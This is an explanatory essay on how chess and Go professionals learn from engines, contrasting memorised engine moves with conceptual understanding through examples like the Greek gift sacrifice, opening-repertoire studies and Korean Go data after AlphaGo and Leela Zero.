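# Rote imitation and conceptual understanding when experts learn from game engines

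## How players study with engines, and what copying and understanding mean

Chess and Go are board games for two players who take turns and can both see everything on the board. In chess, each side starts with sixteen pieces on 64 squares and wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the other side cannot stop or escape. In Go, the players place black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever surrounds more of the board wins. Professionals in both games now do much of their study with engines.

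An engine is a program that plays chess or Go and rates positions and moves. The chess champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and in March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Today's engines are far stronger than any human, so players study with them to beat other people rather than to catch up with the engines. An engine can give them the right move in almost any position, but it can't explain why the move is right.

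Some players memorise the engine's answers, and others work out why they are right. A spectator will have trouble telling the two apart, because both kinds of player make the same move. Anyone who has to approve a plan from an AI that calculates better than they do is in much the same position as these players. Chess and Go are good places to study this problem, because the games leave complete records and the engine can grade every move.

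### What an engine shows

A player studying a position enters it into the engine and gets back a ranked list of candidate moves, a number for each, and the continuation the engine calculates as best for both sides. Chess engines mostly give the number as a score in pawns, so +1.5 means an advantage worth about a pawn and a half. Go engines give a win rate, which is the engine's estimate, from 0 to 100%, of a side's chance of winning from the position. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) describes how Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine from 2017, displays the moves it considered, a win probability for each, and the sequence of play that would follow.

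Another open-source Go engine, KataGo, adds an estimate of the final margin in points. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom the game designer Frank Lantz interviewed in 2026, thinks this made KataGo more useful for learning than any earlier engine, because people already judge Go positions by counting points.

Two parts of the program produce these numbers. One is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose settings come from training. Go engines get most of that training by playing against themselves. Given a position, the network estimates who will win and gives each legal move a probability, which is roughly how promising the move looks at a glance.

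The other part is a search, which checks the first impression by playing moves out. Go engines use a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program follows a promising move, then a promising reply, and so on until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network rates that position, and the program adds the rating to a running average for every move along the path. It then starts again from the original position. Each round is called a playout. Suppose four playouts of the same move end in positions the network rates at 62, 58, 30 and 30%. The move looked fine until the search found a strong reply, which lowered its average to 45%. Moves with better averages get more playouts, so after some thousands of rounds most playouts have gone to a handful of candidates. The engine then plays the move with the most playouts. That move's average is its win rate, and the path the search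 took most often from there is the expected continuation.

Many chess engines search differently. They look at far more positions, rate the end of each line with a small, fast network, and work backwards on the assumption that each side always picks its best move. The player still sees the same kind of output, with moves, numerical ratings and a line of play.

Engines don't give reasons for their evaluations. Morse describes KataGo's network as combining some 502 channels of information into one judgement. A few channels have a plain meaning, such as whether a ladder (a chase in which one side captures a fleeing group step by step) will succeed. Most don't, and although the mathematics is public, nobody can say what the individual settings contribute. Shin and colleagues call Leela Zero's display the "reasoning processes" of the AI, which seems to overstate what it shows. A player might be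 able to reconstruct a reason from the expected continuation. A player can also enter a rejected move, watch the win rate drop and look at the reply that made it drop. Morse studies roughly like this: he guesses that a change will gain half a point, finds that it loses three, and has to work out why for himself.

A 60% win rate from an engine that learned from its own games roughly estimates how often a player would win if two copies of the engine played on from that position. A human playing another human might win much less often if the position demands ten exact moves in a row. Engines also make mistakes. According to Morse, Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked Go player in the world, has called one of KataGo's recommendations an error while commenting on his own games.

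### Win-rate loss

Because an engine can rate any move, it can also grade a human's. Win-rate loss is the win rate after the engine's best move minus the win rate after the move that the player actually made:

win-rate loss = W(best move) − W(move played)

If the best move leaves a player at 60% and the move played leaves them at 48%, the loss is 12 percentage points. If the player chooses the engine's move, the loss is zero.

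Shin and colleagues call this measure the "Human-AI Gap" and use Leela Zero to calculate both terms. They applied it to 1.36 million moves from games between Korean professionals, played from January 2014 to March 2020. The average loss was 3.52 points of win rate per move, but the median was only 1.68, so a minority of big errors pulls the average up. Each player makes about 108 moves in a game, so the average player loses about 380 points per game. The total can exceed 100 because the opponent's errors raise the player's win rate again.

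The measure can miss large mistakes when a game is already decided. A careless move may then lose ten points of territory and hardly change the win rate, while the same mistake in a close game would lower it sharply. More important for comparing copying with understanding, the measure depends only on the move played. A professional who remembers the engine's first choice from last night's study has a loss of zero, and so does one who has never seen the position and works out the same move at the board.

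### Preparation, joseki and computer moves

Before a game, chess players work out moves with an engine and memorise them, and they call these moves their preparation. All chess games start from the same position, so a player can guess which opening the opponent will choose and learn the engine's answers to it many moves deep. Eventually somebody plays a move the player hasn't memorised, and the player is then "out of preparation" and has to think.

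Go has something similar in joseki, standard sequences of moves in one corner of the board that leave both sides about equal. Players studied joseki for centuries before engines existed. Morse thinks the main thing engines taught players about joseki is that a player can break off almost any of them, at almost any moment, if a move elsewhere on the board is more valuable. According to an old Go proverb, a player who learns joseki loses two stones of strength, at least for a while. Such a player knows the right sequence but not why other moves are wrong, and so can't punish an opponent who strays from it.

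Memorised moves can still work very well. In 2026 Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, so he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. He lost the first game and won the other two. In one of the wins, a long and notoriously complicated joseki filled a whole corner. Morse says Shin came through it unharmed because he had memorised KataGo's answers beforehand.

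The first game went worse. It began with a computer move, which is a move that an engine prefers and that strong humans would not find or cannot easily justify. The famous case is AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move in its second game against Lee Sedol, a stone on the fifth line where professionals would not normally have played. In 2026, KataGo approached a corner from an unusual distance on its first turn. The move came with no explanation, and Shin took it as a sign that the engine was going to play tricky moves instead of good ones. By Morse's account, he defended too much as a result, then felt that he had to attack too hard to make up for it, and lost.

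### Rote imitation and conceptual understanding

Rote imitation is reproducing the engine's move in a remembered position or pattern without understanding why it works. It is like looking up a position in a table that lists a move for each one. If the position is in the table, the player plays as well as the engine. If it isn't, the player either finds no match and has no guidance, or mistakes it for a position that is in the table. The second case is worse because the player feels no doubt.

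The philosopher Gilbert Ryle considered a similar problem long before there were engines worth copying. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) argues against the view that acting intelligently means first consulting a true proposition and then carrying it out. He asks the reader to imagine a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but he may still play stupidly, because he has to notice which maxim fits the position and see how to apply it.

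Ryle argues that the opponent can't pick the right maxim at the right moment. This is his reply to the objection that the opponent didn't really know the maxims but had only memorized them, and would play well if he considered the right one at the right moment. If picking a maxim took a further maxim ("use maxim 12 in positions like this one"), applying that one would take another, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* makes the general point that following rules is itself something people do well or badly, so adding more rules only pushes the problem back a step. The same argument applies to engine lines, since a player could memorize a million of them and still need to know when one applies.

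Ryle distinguishes knowing that from knowing how, but the contrast between drill and training in his later book, *The Concept of Mind*, fits engine study even better. Drill produces habits, in which each performance copies the last, while training produces skills, in which each performance changes in the light of earlier ones. A child who has learned a multiplication by rote and a child who calculates it will give the same answer.

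Ryle uses a chess example to show how observers could tell whether a player understands a move. A drunkard makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan. The spectators put it down to luck if they believe that he wouldn't repeat the move in the same situation, wouldn't admire it in someone else's game, couldn't explain why he made it and couldn't even describe the threat he was facing. These are all facts about what he would or could do in other circumstances, not about the move itself.

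The philosopher Alison Hills also describes understanding as a set of abilities. *Understanding Why*, her paper in the journal *Noûs*, distinguishes understanding why something is so from merely knowing why, for instance because an expert said so. Someone who understands has a kind of control over the reasons. If q is the reason why p is true, they can follow another person's explanation of this and give one in their own words. They can infer p from q and, given p, identify q as the reason. They can also do this in a similar case, where the reasons are a bit different and the right conclusion may be different too.

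In chess, p might be "this sacrifice wins" and q the features of the position that make it win. A player who gets p from an engine knows that the move is good. A player who gets q from a coach knows why it is good, but might still be unable to use that knowledge a week later in a slightly different position. In the 1946 address, Ryle describes the difference between having knowledge and being able to use it as one between the "museum-possession and the workshop-possession of knowledge".

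Ryle and Hills disagree about whether understanding requires being able to explain. Ryle thinks that experts often can show what they know but cannot say it, just as a witty person can make good jokes without having a recipe for them. For Hills, giving the explanation is part of understanding. Conceptual understanding, as one result of studying with engines, is used here in Hills's sense. It means grasping what makes a move work, so that a player can adapt it, follow it up and say when it would fail.

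Four tests come out of these abilities, and a table of stored moves should have trouble with each:

1. Altered position. One or two pieces stand on different squares. Does the player notice whether the move still works?
2. Deviation. The opponent doesn't give the reply in the remembered line. Does the player have an answer?
3. Follow-up. The remembered line stops before the advantage is secure. Can the player choose the plan that comes next?
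4. Refutation. What would make the move fail? The player has to name a reply or a feature of the position.

Passing a test of understanding once doesn't prove much. The player may have been lucky, or may have memorised the altered position as well. The tests are useful only in positions the player has not studied.

### The bishop sacrifice on h7

The classic bishop sacrifice, also called the Greek gift, is a good test of these definitions because nearly every club player has seen it and many have lost games by playing it at the wrong time. In chess notation, columns are lettered a to h from White's left, and rows are numbered 1 to 8 from White's side. A bishop or a knight is worth about three pawns.

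Exeter Chess Club's *The Greek Gift* takes its main examples from Gioachino Greco, an Italian player of the early 1600s. In one of them, the sacrifice is ready after seven moves by each side. White has a bishop on d3, a knight on f3 and pawns on c3, d4, e5 and h4. White's other pieces haven't moved, so the queen is on d1 and the other bishop is on c1. Black has castled, with the king on g8, a rook on f8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. Black also has knights on c6 and d5, a pawn on e6 and a bishop on a5.

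White's bishop takes the pawn on h7 with check, and the king takes the bishop. White's knight goes to g5 with another check. The king returns to g8, and White's queen goes to h5, threatening mate on h7. Black can avoid mate by giving up the queen for the knight. If Black instead moves the rook from f8 to e8 to make room for the king, White's queen chases the king to e7 and mates it there.

A copyist remembers roughly the ideal form of the sacrifice given in *The Greek Gift (generally)*: bishop takes h7, knight to g5, queen to h5, mate on h7. Copyists play it when they see a bishop aiming at h7, a knight on f3, a castled black king and no black knight on f6.

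*When Does The Greek Gift Sacrifice Make Sense?*, an article by the chess shop USCF Sales, gives the fullest list of conditions for the sacrifice to work, with reasons. White's bishop must be on the diagonal that leads to h7. Only the king may guard h7, so a black knight on f6 makes the sacrifice fail, and a white pawn on e5 is a good sign because it keeps knights off f6. White's knight must be able to reach g5, and the queen must be able to reach h5. Finally, Black must have no way to add another guard to h7 once the queen is on h5, a condition the article calls the most overlooked.

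If Black's dark-squared bishop is on e7 instead of a5 and White's h-pawn is back on h2, with everything else unchanged, the position looks the same to a player who has only copied the sacrifice. But the sacrifice now fails, because the bishop on e7 guards g5 and Black can take the knight when it gives check there. White has then given up a bishop and a knight for one pawn. If White's other bishop recaptures on g5, Black's queen takes it from d8. If White's queen first gives check on h5, Black's bishop retreats to h6 and blocks.

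White also wins if the black bishop stays on e7 and the h-pawn is on h4 again. This line closely follows another of the Greco games in the Exeter collection. Black can still take the knight on g5, but the h-pawn recaptures, which opens the h-file for the rook on h1. The queen then comes to h5, the pawn advances to g6 and blocks the king's escape through f7, and Black can't stop the queen from mating on h8. A player who had memorized the rule "never with a bishop on e7" would miss this win. To get both cases right, a player has to know what the knight does on g5 and see that the rook can do that job here.

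Opponents also deviate. After the knight's check on g5, Black's king may step forward to g6 or h6 instead of retreating, which looks like a blunder but sometimes wins. USCF Sales offers three plans against the king on g6: a queen check on d3, the advance of the h-pawn, or the queen to g4. The best plan depends on the position, and in Greco's it is the h-pawn's advance. When the pawn moves from h4 to h5 with check, a king that goes to f5 is mated by the g-pawn moving to g4. If the king goes to h6 instead, the knight takes on f7 with check, opening the line for the bishop on c1 to give check too, and Black loses the queen.

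White's bishop on c1 is easy to overlook in the Greek gift sacrifice because it never moves. *Does The Greek Gift Live Up To Its Name?*, a blog post by the amateur player HarshSaberTwitch, lists it as the first thing to check, because Black's king isn't safe on h6 if White has a bishop on the diagonal from c1. In a game between John De Soyres and Arthur Skipworth in Boston in 1880, White had already traded off this bishop on move five. Everything else looked right, and White sacrificed on h7. Skipworth's king went to h6, and White had to use a move to put the queen on d2 and take over the diagonal. According to the third part of *The Classic Bishop Sacrifice*, a series on Chess.com, Black could then have ended the mating attack by moving the queen to d7, out of reach of the knight, leaving White with a rook and two pawns against two bishops. Skipworth blundered by taking the knight instead.

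The follow-up takes more understanding than the sacrifice itself. In Greco's position, with White's queen on h5 and Black's rook just moved to e8, White first takes the f7 pawn with check and returns to h5 with check. The queen then checks on h7 and h8 and mates by taking the pawn on g7. Checking on h7 straight away is more natural, but the same sequence then fails to mate because Black's pawn on f7 stands between the queen on g7 and the king on e7. White's pawn on e5 helps by covering d6 and f6. According to the Exeter page, a queen and knight cannot force the mate without a little help from a pawn.

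White's aim is to take the e7 square away from the king or make that square unsafe. The second part of *The Classic Bishop Sacrifice* describes this as a major strategy in the whole attack, and mentions bishop moves to g5, a3 or b4 as ways of doing it. Edgard Colle won a well-known game against John O'Hanlon at Nice in 1930 with the sacrifice, and masters disagreed for decades over whether it would have beaten the best defence. Analysis by Max Euwe, a former world champion, and Hans Kramer gave White only a draw. Edward Lasker, an American master, eventually settled the argument by finding a forced win. The key is a one-square move by the b-pawn, which lets the bishop come out to a3, where it covers e7. Nobody would find that move by remembering the pattern. Understanding the pattern tells a player what to look for, but the player still has to calculate, and even people who understood it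 very well took years to find the move.

Last, the player has to say what would refute the sacrifice. White's earlier moves force Black's replies, but the queen's move to h5 is not a check, so Black gets one free turn. Black can use it to guard h7 again with a knight on f6 or f8, or a bishop on f5. None of these defences works in Greco's position. The pawns on d7 and e6 shut in the bishop on c8. The knight on d5 can go back to f6, but the pawn on e5 takes it and White still threatens mate. Without that pawn, the same knight move would win for Black. In *The Classic Bxh7 sacrifice*, a thread on a chess forum, one player who presumably knew the first three moves perfectly reports having learned about the bishop on f5 the hard way.

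A player might also consistently pass the tests of altered positions, deviations and follow-ups but be unable to give the refutation when asked. This would be trained judgement, a reliable sense of which moves are good that the player has gained by practising with an engine but cannot explain.

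## What happens when a chess game leaves prepared engine lines

Chess players face two of the tests of understanding in almost every serious game, because opponents deviate from memorised lines and the lines end before the game does. Game records show roughly where a player's preparation ran out. It is harder to tell whether a bad move soon afterwards means the player had only copied the engine.

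### How a prepared line ends

A player who prepares with an engine builds a tree of moves from the starting position. On the player's own turns, the tree needs only one move, usually the engine's first choice or one nearly as good that opponents are less likely to have studied. On the opponent's turns, it needs an answer to every plausible reply, so it branches. The player follows each branch until the engine's evaluation of the position looks satisfactory, then memorizes the tree by repetition.

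During the game, the player may reach the end of a branch and know the engine's rating of the position but not the next move. Or the opponent may play a move the tree leaves out. If the player left it out because the engine rated it poorly, they know it is probably a mistake, but they still have to find the reply that punishes it. It's worse if the opponent prepared the surprise at home, because then only the player has to work out what to do.

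The memorised moves give little help at this point, because the purpose of a move is often to prevent something that never appears in the line. In the main line of the Ruy Lopez opening, White's ninth move is to push a pawn one square to h3. This keeps Black's bishop off g4, where it would pin the knight that White needs to support a pawn on d4. A player who memorises the line sees the pawn move but not the bishop move it prevents. To find the reason with an engine, the player would have to enter a different ninth move and see the bishop go to g4.

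Frank Marshall left this line one move earlier in a famous game against José Raúl Capablanca in New York in 1918. Speelman (2026) discusses his gambit in *Beware the Centaur's Hooves*, a column on how engine-assisted novelties unsettle even the strongest players. Black usually protects the e5 pawn on the eighth move by advancing the d-pawn one square. Marshall advanced it two squares, giving up the e5 pawn for an attack. There were no engines in 1918, but Marshall had worked out the idea beforehand, and Capablanca had to meet it at the board.

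By move 14, Capablanca was a pawn ahead, but his rook on a1, knight on b1 and bishop on c1 hadn't moved. Marshall had a knight on g4, a bishop on d6 and a queen on h4, all close to the white king. Capablanca's queen on f3 was attacking an undefended rook on a8. If he had taken it, Marshall's queen would have captured the pawn on f2 with check, forcing the king to h1, and then taken the rook on e1 with mate. Capablanca pushed his d-pawn to d4 instead, which opened a diagonal for the bishop on c1. Over the next nine moves he walked his king from g1 to c2, away from the attack, and he won on move 36.

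A player who is out of preparation can therefore beat one who isn't, as Capablanca did, though few players are as strong as he was. His win is also weak evidence about the soundness of the gambit, which grandmasters still play with a better eleventh move for Black.

### Why a better position can be hard to play

Players stop analysing a branch when the engine's evaluation is good, so they tend to leave preparation in good positions without knowing how to play them. The evaluation is based on play at the engine's level.

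Sometimes the advantage depends on a few exact moves. Suppose White wins only by finding five particular moves in a row, and any other move loses. The engine finds all five and rates the position as won. A human with an 80% chance of finding each move has only about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of finding all five. That player would be better off with a small advantage that several different moves preserve, even though the engine rates it lower. Real positions rarely require such precision, and a strong player's chances vary a lot from move to move, but small risks add up in the same way.

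In other positions no single move matters much, and the advantage depends on a plan that takes fifteen or twenty moves. White may have to move a knight to a better square, exchange a particular bishop and only then open a file for the rooks. An engine's list is especially unhelpful here because it may show five moves within a tenth of a pawn of each other, and a player who picks one without knowing the plan may undo it on the next turn. Each of these moves lowers the engine's evaluation only slightly, so the player gradually loses the advantage without any visible blunder.

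Before engines, players had to understand more of the reasons behind their moves. According to The New Atlantis, they memorised common sequences but also developed general principles, since human memory is limited. One is that "a knight on the rim is dim", because a knight at the edge of the board has few squares to go to. Such principles are sometimes wrong, but unlike an engine line, which is almost always right but applies to only one position, they can guide a player in a position nobody has seen before.

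### What the players report

The third game of the 2026 world championship match in Geneva is a good example. The challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, had White against the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju. The Pioneer's *Gukesh out-prepares Sindarov as third game ends in draw* (2026) quotes both players from the press conference. On the fifth move, Gukesh put a bishop on e7. Sindarov and his team had checked this move, but "not that deep". Gukesh played his next moves almost instantly, while Sindarov used up his time. Sindarov thought Gukesh knew everything until about move 15.

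Sindarov also thought he had left the opening with a very good position. He started to understand that it was completely equal only in the endgame. By then he was short of time, and the rules give each player 120 minutes for the first 40 moves, with no extra seconds per move until move 41 (Lichess, *FIDE World Chess Championship 2026 • Game 3*, 2026). By Gukesh's account, Sindarov had about seven seconds left for his last move. The game ended in a draw.

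Gukesh gave a different account of the same position. He knew that it was about equal, but he found his own pawn structure a little ugly, so he expected a real game. He felt comfortable because he had far more time and because "I knew some of the plans in this structure". But he later noticed that his bishop was out of play and that his rook, though useful on a4, would be badly placed if White attacked his king. He had to act before the position became unpleasant.

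Gukesh credited his team with the line, and they seem to have given him some of the ideas along with the moves. Sindarov went wrong by misjudging the position. Neither case quite fits the classic story, in which a player gets an excellent position from the engine and has no idea what to do with it. Players may be reluctant to tell that story about themselves, and what they say minutes after a game is only a rough guide to what they knew during it.

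Gukesh later used surprise more aggressively. In the seventh game he chose what Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 7* (2026) describes as a rare and combative setup, and Sindarov had to defend a difficult position with very little time, but drew. In the ninth, two points behind, Gukesh played the Modern Defence, in which Black lets White occupy the centre and attacks it later. Both players made mistakes, and ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026) calls it the most error-ridden game of the match. According to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026), Gukesh was close to losing until Sindarov blundered on move 32. The errors look like the result of two very well-prepared players having to think for themselves, but both were also in severe time trouble, and we can't tell from the moves which was the cause.

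Older accounts are more general and more critical. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik complains in *AI ruined chess. Now it's making the game beautiful again* (2020) that top players sometimes play half a game or even a whole one from memory, and that the preparation isn't even their own, since "you play your computer's preparation". In *Wetware* (2022), the English grandmaster Luke McShane describes how this happens during study. He admits that he has stared at the screen like everyone else, and that "when Stockfish is running, my brain goes to sleep" (Stockfish is the strongest open-source chess engine). He finds that players don't remember answers unless they have first asked a question. This suggests that the trouble after move 15 may start weeks earlier, when the player accepts the engine's move without asking what was wrong with the alternatives.

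### The case for memorising

Some top players think this criticism misses the point. *Notes on Chess and AI*, an essay by one of them, argues that "the goal of playing chess is to win chess games", not to create art or show understanding, and that strong players use whatever helps them win. On this view, a professional should memorise a line if it wins more points than one they understand.

A lot of this argument's strength comes from the time limit. Under the Geneva rules, a player has an average of three minutes for each of the first 40 moves. A player who plays 15 of them from memory has nearly five minutes for each of the other 25. Gukesh's advantage in the third game was largely extra time, since the position was equal. Memory also protects players in sharp openings, where one bad move can lose the game before understanding can help.

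Another argument for memorizing openings is efficiency. Philippe Chassy and Fernand Gobet, two psychologists who study chess expertise, describe opening knowledge as "compiled search", the product of decades of analysis by many people, which a player can learn without repeating the work. Nobody could rederive all of it at the board, and a player who insisted on understanding every move before using it would have a very small repertoire.

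If winning is the goal, though, copying isn't necessarily the best way to study. The player still has to convert the position after the line ends, and memorising another branch leaves less time to learn the plans that come after it. Players and coaches disagree about how to divide that time. The essay's principle can't settle this, because someone who only wants to win also has reason to learn plans if that scores more points. The principle does establish that memorising without understanding can be a sensible choice, so a grandmaster having done it doesn't show whether they could have understood the moves.

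### How far experts follow known openings

Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, tried to measure how much of this material players have memorised. They distinguish knowledge that applies in many situations, such as principles and tactical patterns, from knowledge that applies in only one, such as opening lines. People usually learn the second kind by rote.

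Chassy and Gobet took 76,562 games from 2008 between players rated from 1600 to 2399. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% of the points. For each game, the program Fritz 12 found the move at which the players left its tree of known openings. Chassy and Gobet assumed that whoever left the tree first knew every move up to that point. They counted each side's move separately, so a move by White and a reply by Black count as two. On average, a game lasted about 79 moves and stayed in the tree for 17, or about a fifth of its length.

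To get from depth to the size of a memory, they assumed that a player prepares one move for each position and that the opponent always has the same number of plausible replies, n. With White, a repertoire that is d moves deep then contains

1 + n + n + n² + n² + …

moves, with d terms in the sum. For a master, d is 18. If n is 3, the White repertoire comes to 39,364 moves and the Black one, which branches from the very first move, to 59,046.

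| Level | Rating | Average depth | Repertoire if n = 2 | Repertoire if n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class B | 1600–1799 | 14.3 | 889 | 10,930 |
| Class A | 1800–1999 | 15.6 | 2,297 | 32,800 |
| Candidate master | 2000–2199 | 16.7 | 2,553 | 59,044 |
| Master | 2200–2399 | 18.0 | 3,577 | 98,410 |

Chassy and Gobet conclude that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. The depths are solid, but the total depends heavily on n, and using 2 instead of 3 makes it 27 times smaller. The total also includes the opponent's moves, and the player's own replies come to only about 39,000. The table does clearly show that the amount to memorise rises quickly with depth. For n = 3, masters need nine times as much material as Class B players to go less than two full moves deeper.

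A player can leave the tree without running out of knowledge, by playing a prepared novelty, or stay in it by finding good moves without having learned them. Chassy and Gobet respond to the second possibility by arguing that someone picking at random among master-like moves would follow theory for 18 moves only about four times in 100,000. But good players don't pick at random, and known openings consist largely of moves that good players find natural. The sample stops below grandmaster level and dates from 2008. Gukesh's 15 moves in Geneva would count as about 30 by the study's measure, although that was one deep line and not an average.

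Chassy and Gobet didn't grade the moves played after the game left the opening tree, which is where the player's difficulty begins. They do report an experiment that comes closer, in which Merim Bilalić and colleagues gave players positions from openings they specialised in and from openings they didn't play. The players were better at remembering positions and solving problems in their own openings, by about one standard deviation of skill, or 200 rating points. Chassy and Gobet say that a grandmaster would play only at the level of a master outside her specialty.

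### Harder positions or missing understanding

Even grandmasters who understand their openings well would play worse outside them, so a drop of 200 points does not prove that much of their skill is memorised. They have seen hundreds of similar positions in their own openings and know which plans usually work there. An unfamiliar opening forces them to calculate more in less time. Opponents add to the difficulty by choosing surprises that lead to complicated positions.

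Grading the moves with an engine also distorts the picture, because a memorised engine move is graded as losing nothing. If a player loses an average of 0.15 pawns per move when thinking unaided, the player's graph will show zero for 15 moves and then jump to 0.15 when preparation ends. Capablanca's graph would jump too, though to a lower number. The jump marks where the player's memory stopped. Showing that the player had copied without understanding would require moves after the jump that are worse than the same player's moves in equally difficult positions unrelated to the preparation.

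An experiment could separate the two causes. Researchers would recruit players of equal strength and have them all study the same engine lines for the same total time. Half would learn only the moves, and the other half would also study each move's purpose and what would refute it. Everyone would then play on from the end of a line, from a position where the opponent has deviated, and from control positions in openings that neither group had studied. A separate panel of equally strong players would play all the positions without preparation, so that the researchers could choose controls as difficult as the other positions.

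Suppose players who were taught only the moves lose 0.20 pawns per move after preparation ends, and players who were also taught the moves' purposes lose 0.12, while both groups lose 0.15 in the control positions. The first group does 0.05 worse than in the controls and the second does 0.03 better, so learning the purposes accounts for a difference of 0.08. If both groups did equally badly after preparation, the difficulty of the positions could explain the drop. Neither Chassy and Gobet nor the specialisation experiment varied how players had learned their openings, so neither makes this comparison.

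Game records allow a weaker version. Clock times often show where preparation ends, because a player who has been making instant moves stops to think for 20 minutes. Researchers could compare the quality of the next ten moves with the same player's moves in positions of similar difficulty from other games. They would still have to guess whether a player had studied the ideas or only memorized the moves.

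### Chess960 as a test

Another approach is to take the preparation away. In Chess960, also called Fischer random chess after Bobby Fischer, the former world champion who introduced it, the players draw the arrangement of the pieces behind the pawns at random shortly before the game. The two bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours and the king must stand between the rooks, which leaves 960 possible starting positions. If a master needs about 98,000 moves for a repertoire from one starting position, the same coverage of all 960 would take about 94 million.

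If a player's results depend on copied lines, that player should do worse in Chess960 than others with the same rating in ordinary chess. A fall in quality alone would not be evidence of copying, because everyone plays the first moves of a Chess960 game worse than an opening they know by heart.

Even a large gap between the Chess960 results of two equally rated players would be hard to interpret, because Chess960 removes not only the memorised lines but also much of what players understand about ordinary openings, such as where the knights belong and how to attack a king that has castled behind three pawns. Someone who understands the Ruy Lopez thoroughly may be almost as lost as someone who has memorised it, while a player who calculates quickly could do well without much understanding or memorisation. The middlegame is probably a better place to look for understanding. By move 20 or so,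 many Chess960 games have reached positions that look fairly normal, and a player who understands typical plans should be able to use them again.

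## What Go professionals learned from moves alone and from moves with evaluations

Go's history provides something close to the experiment that chess lacks. For 19 months, professionals could study the moves of an engine stronger than any of them but couldn't query it. Then engines became available that rated every move and showed what would follow. Shin and colleagues used the dates when the moves and then the evaluations became available to test whether professionals learn from an engine's moves alone, or only once they also see its evaluations.

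### AlphaGo's games and Leela Zero's analysis

AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind, never released the program, so after the match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 professionals had only its games to study. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), a longer early version of the same research, lists 64 later games against human champions, all of which AlphaGo won, and 50 games it played against itself, which DeepMind published in May 2017. With the five games against Lee, that makes about 120. Players argued heatedly about why AlphaGo had chosen a move and what it would have done against a different reply, but they could only guess.

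Leela Zero came out on 25 October 2017, and anyone could run it. A program called Lizzie displayed Leela Zero's ratings and expected continuations, graphed the win rate over the whole game, and let players test their own moves.

Shin and colleagues describe a Go player as able to improve both how they judge positions and how they choose moves based on that judgement. AlphaGo's games showed only the moves it chose. Leela Zero also showed its evaluations, so a player who had felt comfortably ahead could discover that the engine gave them a 35% chance of winning.

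### What changed in professional play

Shin and colleagues collected the results of 30,995 games between 357 Korean professionals, but complete move records exist for only some of the games. At an average of 216 moves per game, the 1.36 million moves they graded come from roughly 6,300 of the games.

Shin and colleagues split the moves into three periods (before AlphaGo's match, between the match and Leela Zero's release, and after the release) and plotted the average win-rate loss for each block of ten moves. In all three periods, the loss is small at the start, largest around a player's 31st to 60th moves, and smaller again towards the end. They suspect that moves get harder as the stones begin to affect one another, then easier as the board fills up and leaves fewer options.

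The curve barely moved after AlphaGo. It dropped clearly after Leela Zero, but only for each player's first 50 moves, or about the first 100 stones on the board. From each player's 51st move to the 140th, the curve for the last period overlaps the one from before AlphaGo.

An average can also fall because stronger players happen to play more games. To rule this out, Shin and colleagues took each player's average loss over the first 50 moves in each month and fitted the equation

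loss of player i in month t = αᵢ + τₜ + εᵢₜ

Here αᵢ is a constant for each player, τₜ is an effect shared by all players in a given month, and εᵢₜ is the remainder. Since αᵢ accounts for each player's usual skill, τₜ shows whether the same players were improving. Most of the monthly effects were too small to distinguish from chance until Leela Zero's release, and most of those after it show a significant fall in the loss.

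### Players in military service

Professionals might have improved in late 2017 for some reason unrelated to the engines, so Shin and colleagues used players in military service as a comparison group. South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military before they turn 29. Players in service spend most of their time on base, with a short leave every other month. They can play in at most one tournament a month, and they have neither the time nor a powerful enough computer to study with an engine. The group consisted of players who were serving when the engines appeared and went without them for at least six months. Their win-rate loss stayed flat except in April 2018.

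The 2020 version estimates the difference using a method called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change among players in service from the change among players with access, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out. Between AlphaGo's match and Leela Zero's release, players with access improved by 0.076 points of win rate per move relative to players in service (standard error 0.133). After the release, the relative improvement was 0.278 points per move (standard error 0.094), or about 14 points over a player's first 50 moves. Only the later improvement is statistically significant.

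Shin, Kim and Kim also checked whether military service itself makes people worse at Go. They found no significant difference between players who served in 2015, before any strong engine existed, and everyone else.

The estimate for the AlphaGo period is very uncertain, though, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a relative improvement of about 0.34 points to a worsening of 0.18. This range includes the 0.278 found after Leela Zero, so the military comparison can't show that AlphaGo's games taught players less than Leela Zero did. The evidence for that is the flat trend among players as a whole. The players in service also missed every benefit of engines at once, including training partners and opponents who had studied with them. Their results are good evidence that access mattered, but we can't tell from them which part of it did.

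*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) also finds that access to engines mattered. Move quality improved more in China and South Korea than in Japan, where professionals were slower to take up engines.

### Whether the evaluations made the difference

Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned once they could observe the engine's "reasoning processes". In the 2020 version, they add that AI will improve human decisions more if people can understand its output instead of having to memorise it.

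But Leela Zero doesn't give reasons. The Go teacher antti (2020), in *How should we learn from the AI?*, compares studying with an engine to hiring the world's strongest player as a tutor who can only show variations and say "good" or "bad". Calling this output reasoning makes the result look like evidence of conceptual understanding. The result shows that having Leela Zero helped, but Leela Zero differed from a collection of AlphaGo's games in several ways.

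| What a player could get | AlphaGo's published games | Leela Zero with Lizzie |
|---|---|---|
| The engine's moves | Yes | Yes |
| Win rates for the moves it considered | No | Yes |
| Expected continuations | Only the one actually played | One for each candidate |
| Analysis of the player's own games | No | Yes |
| Answers to "what if I play here?" | No | Yes |
| Practice games | No | Yes |
| Amount of material | About 120 games | Unlimited |

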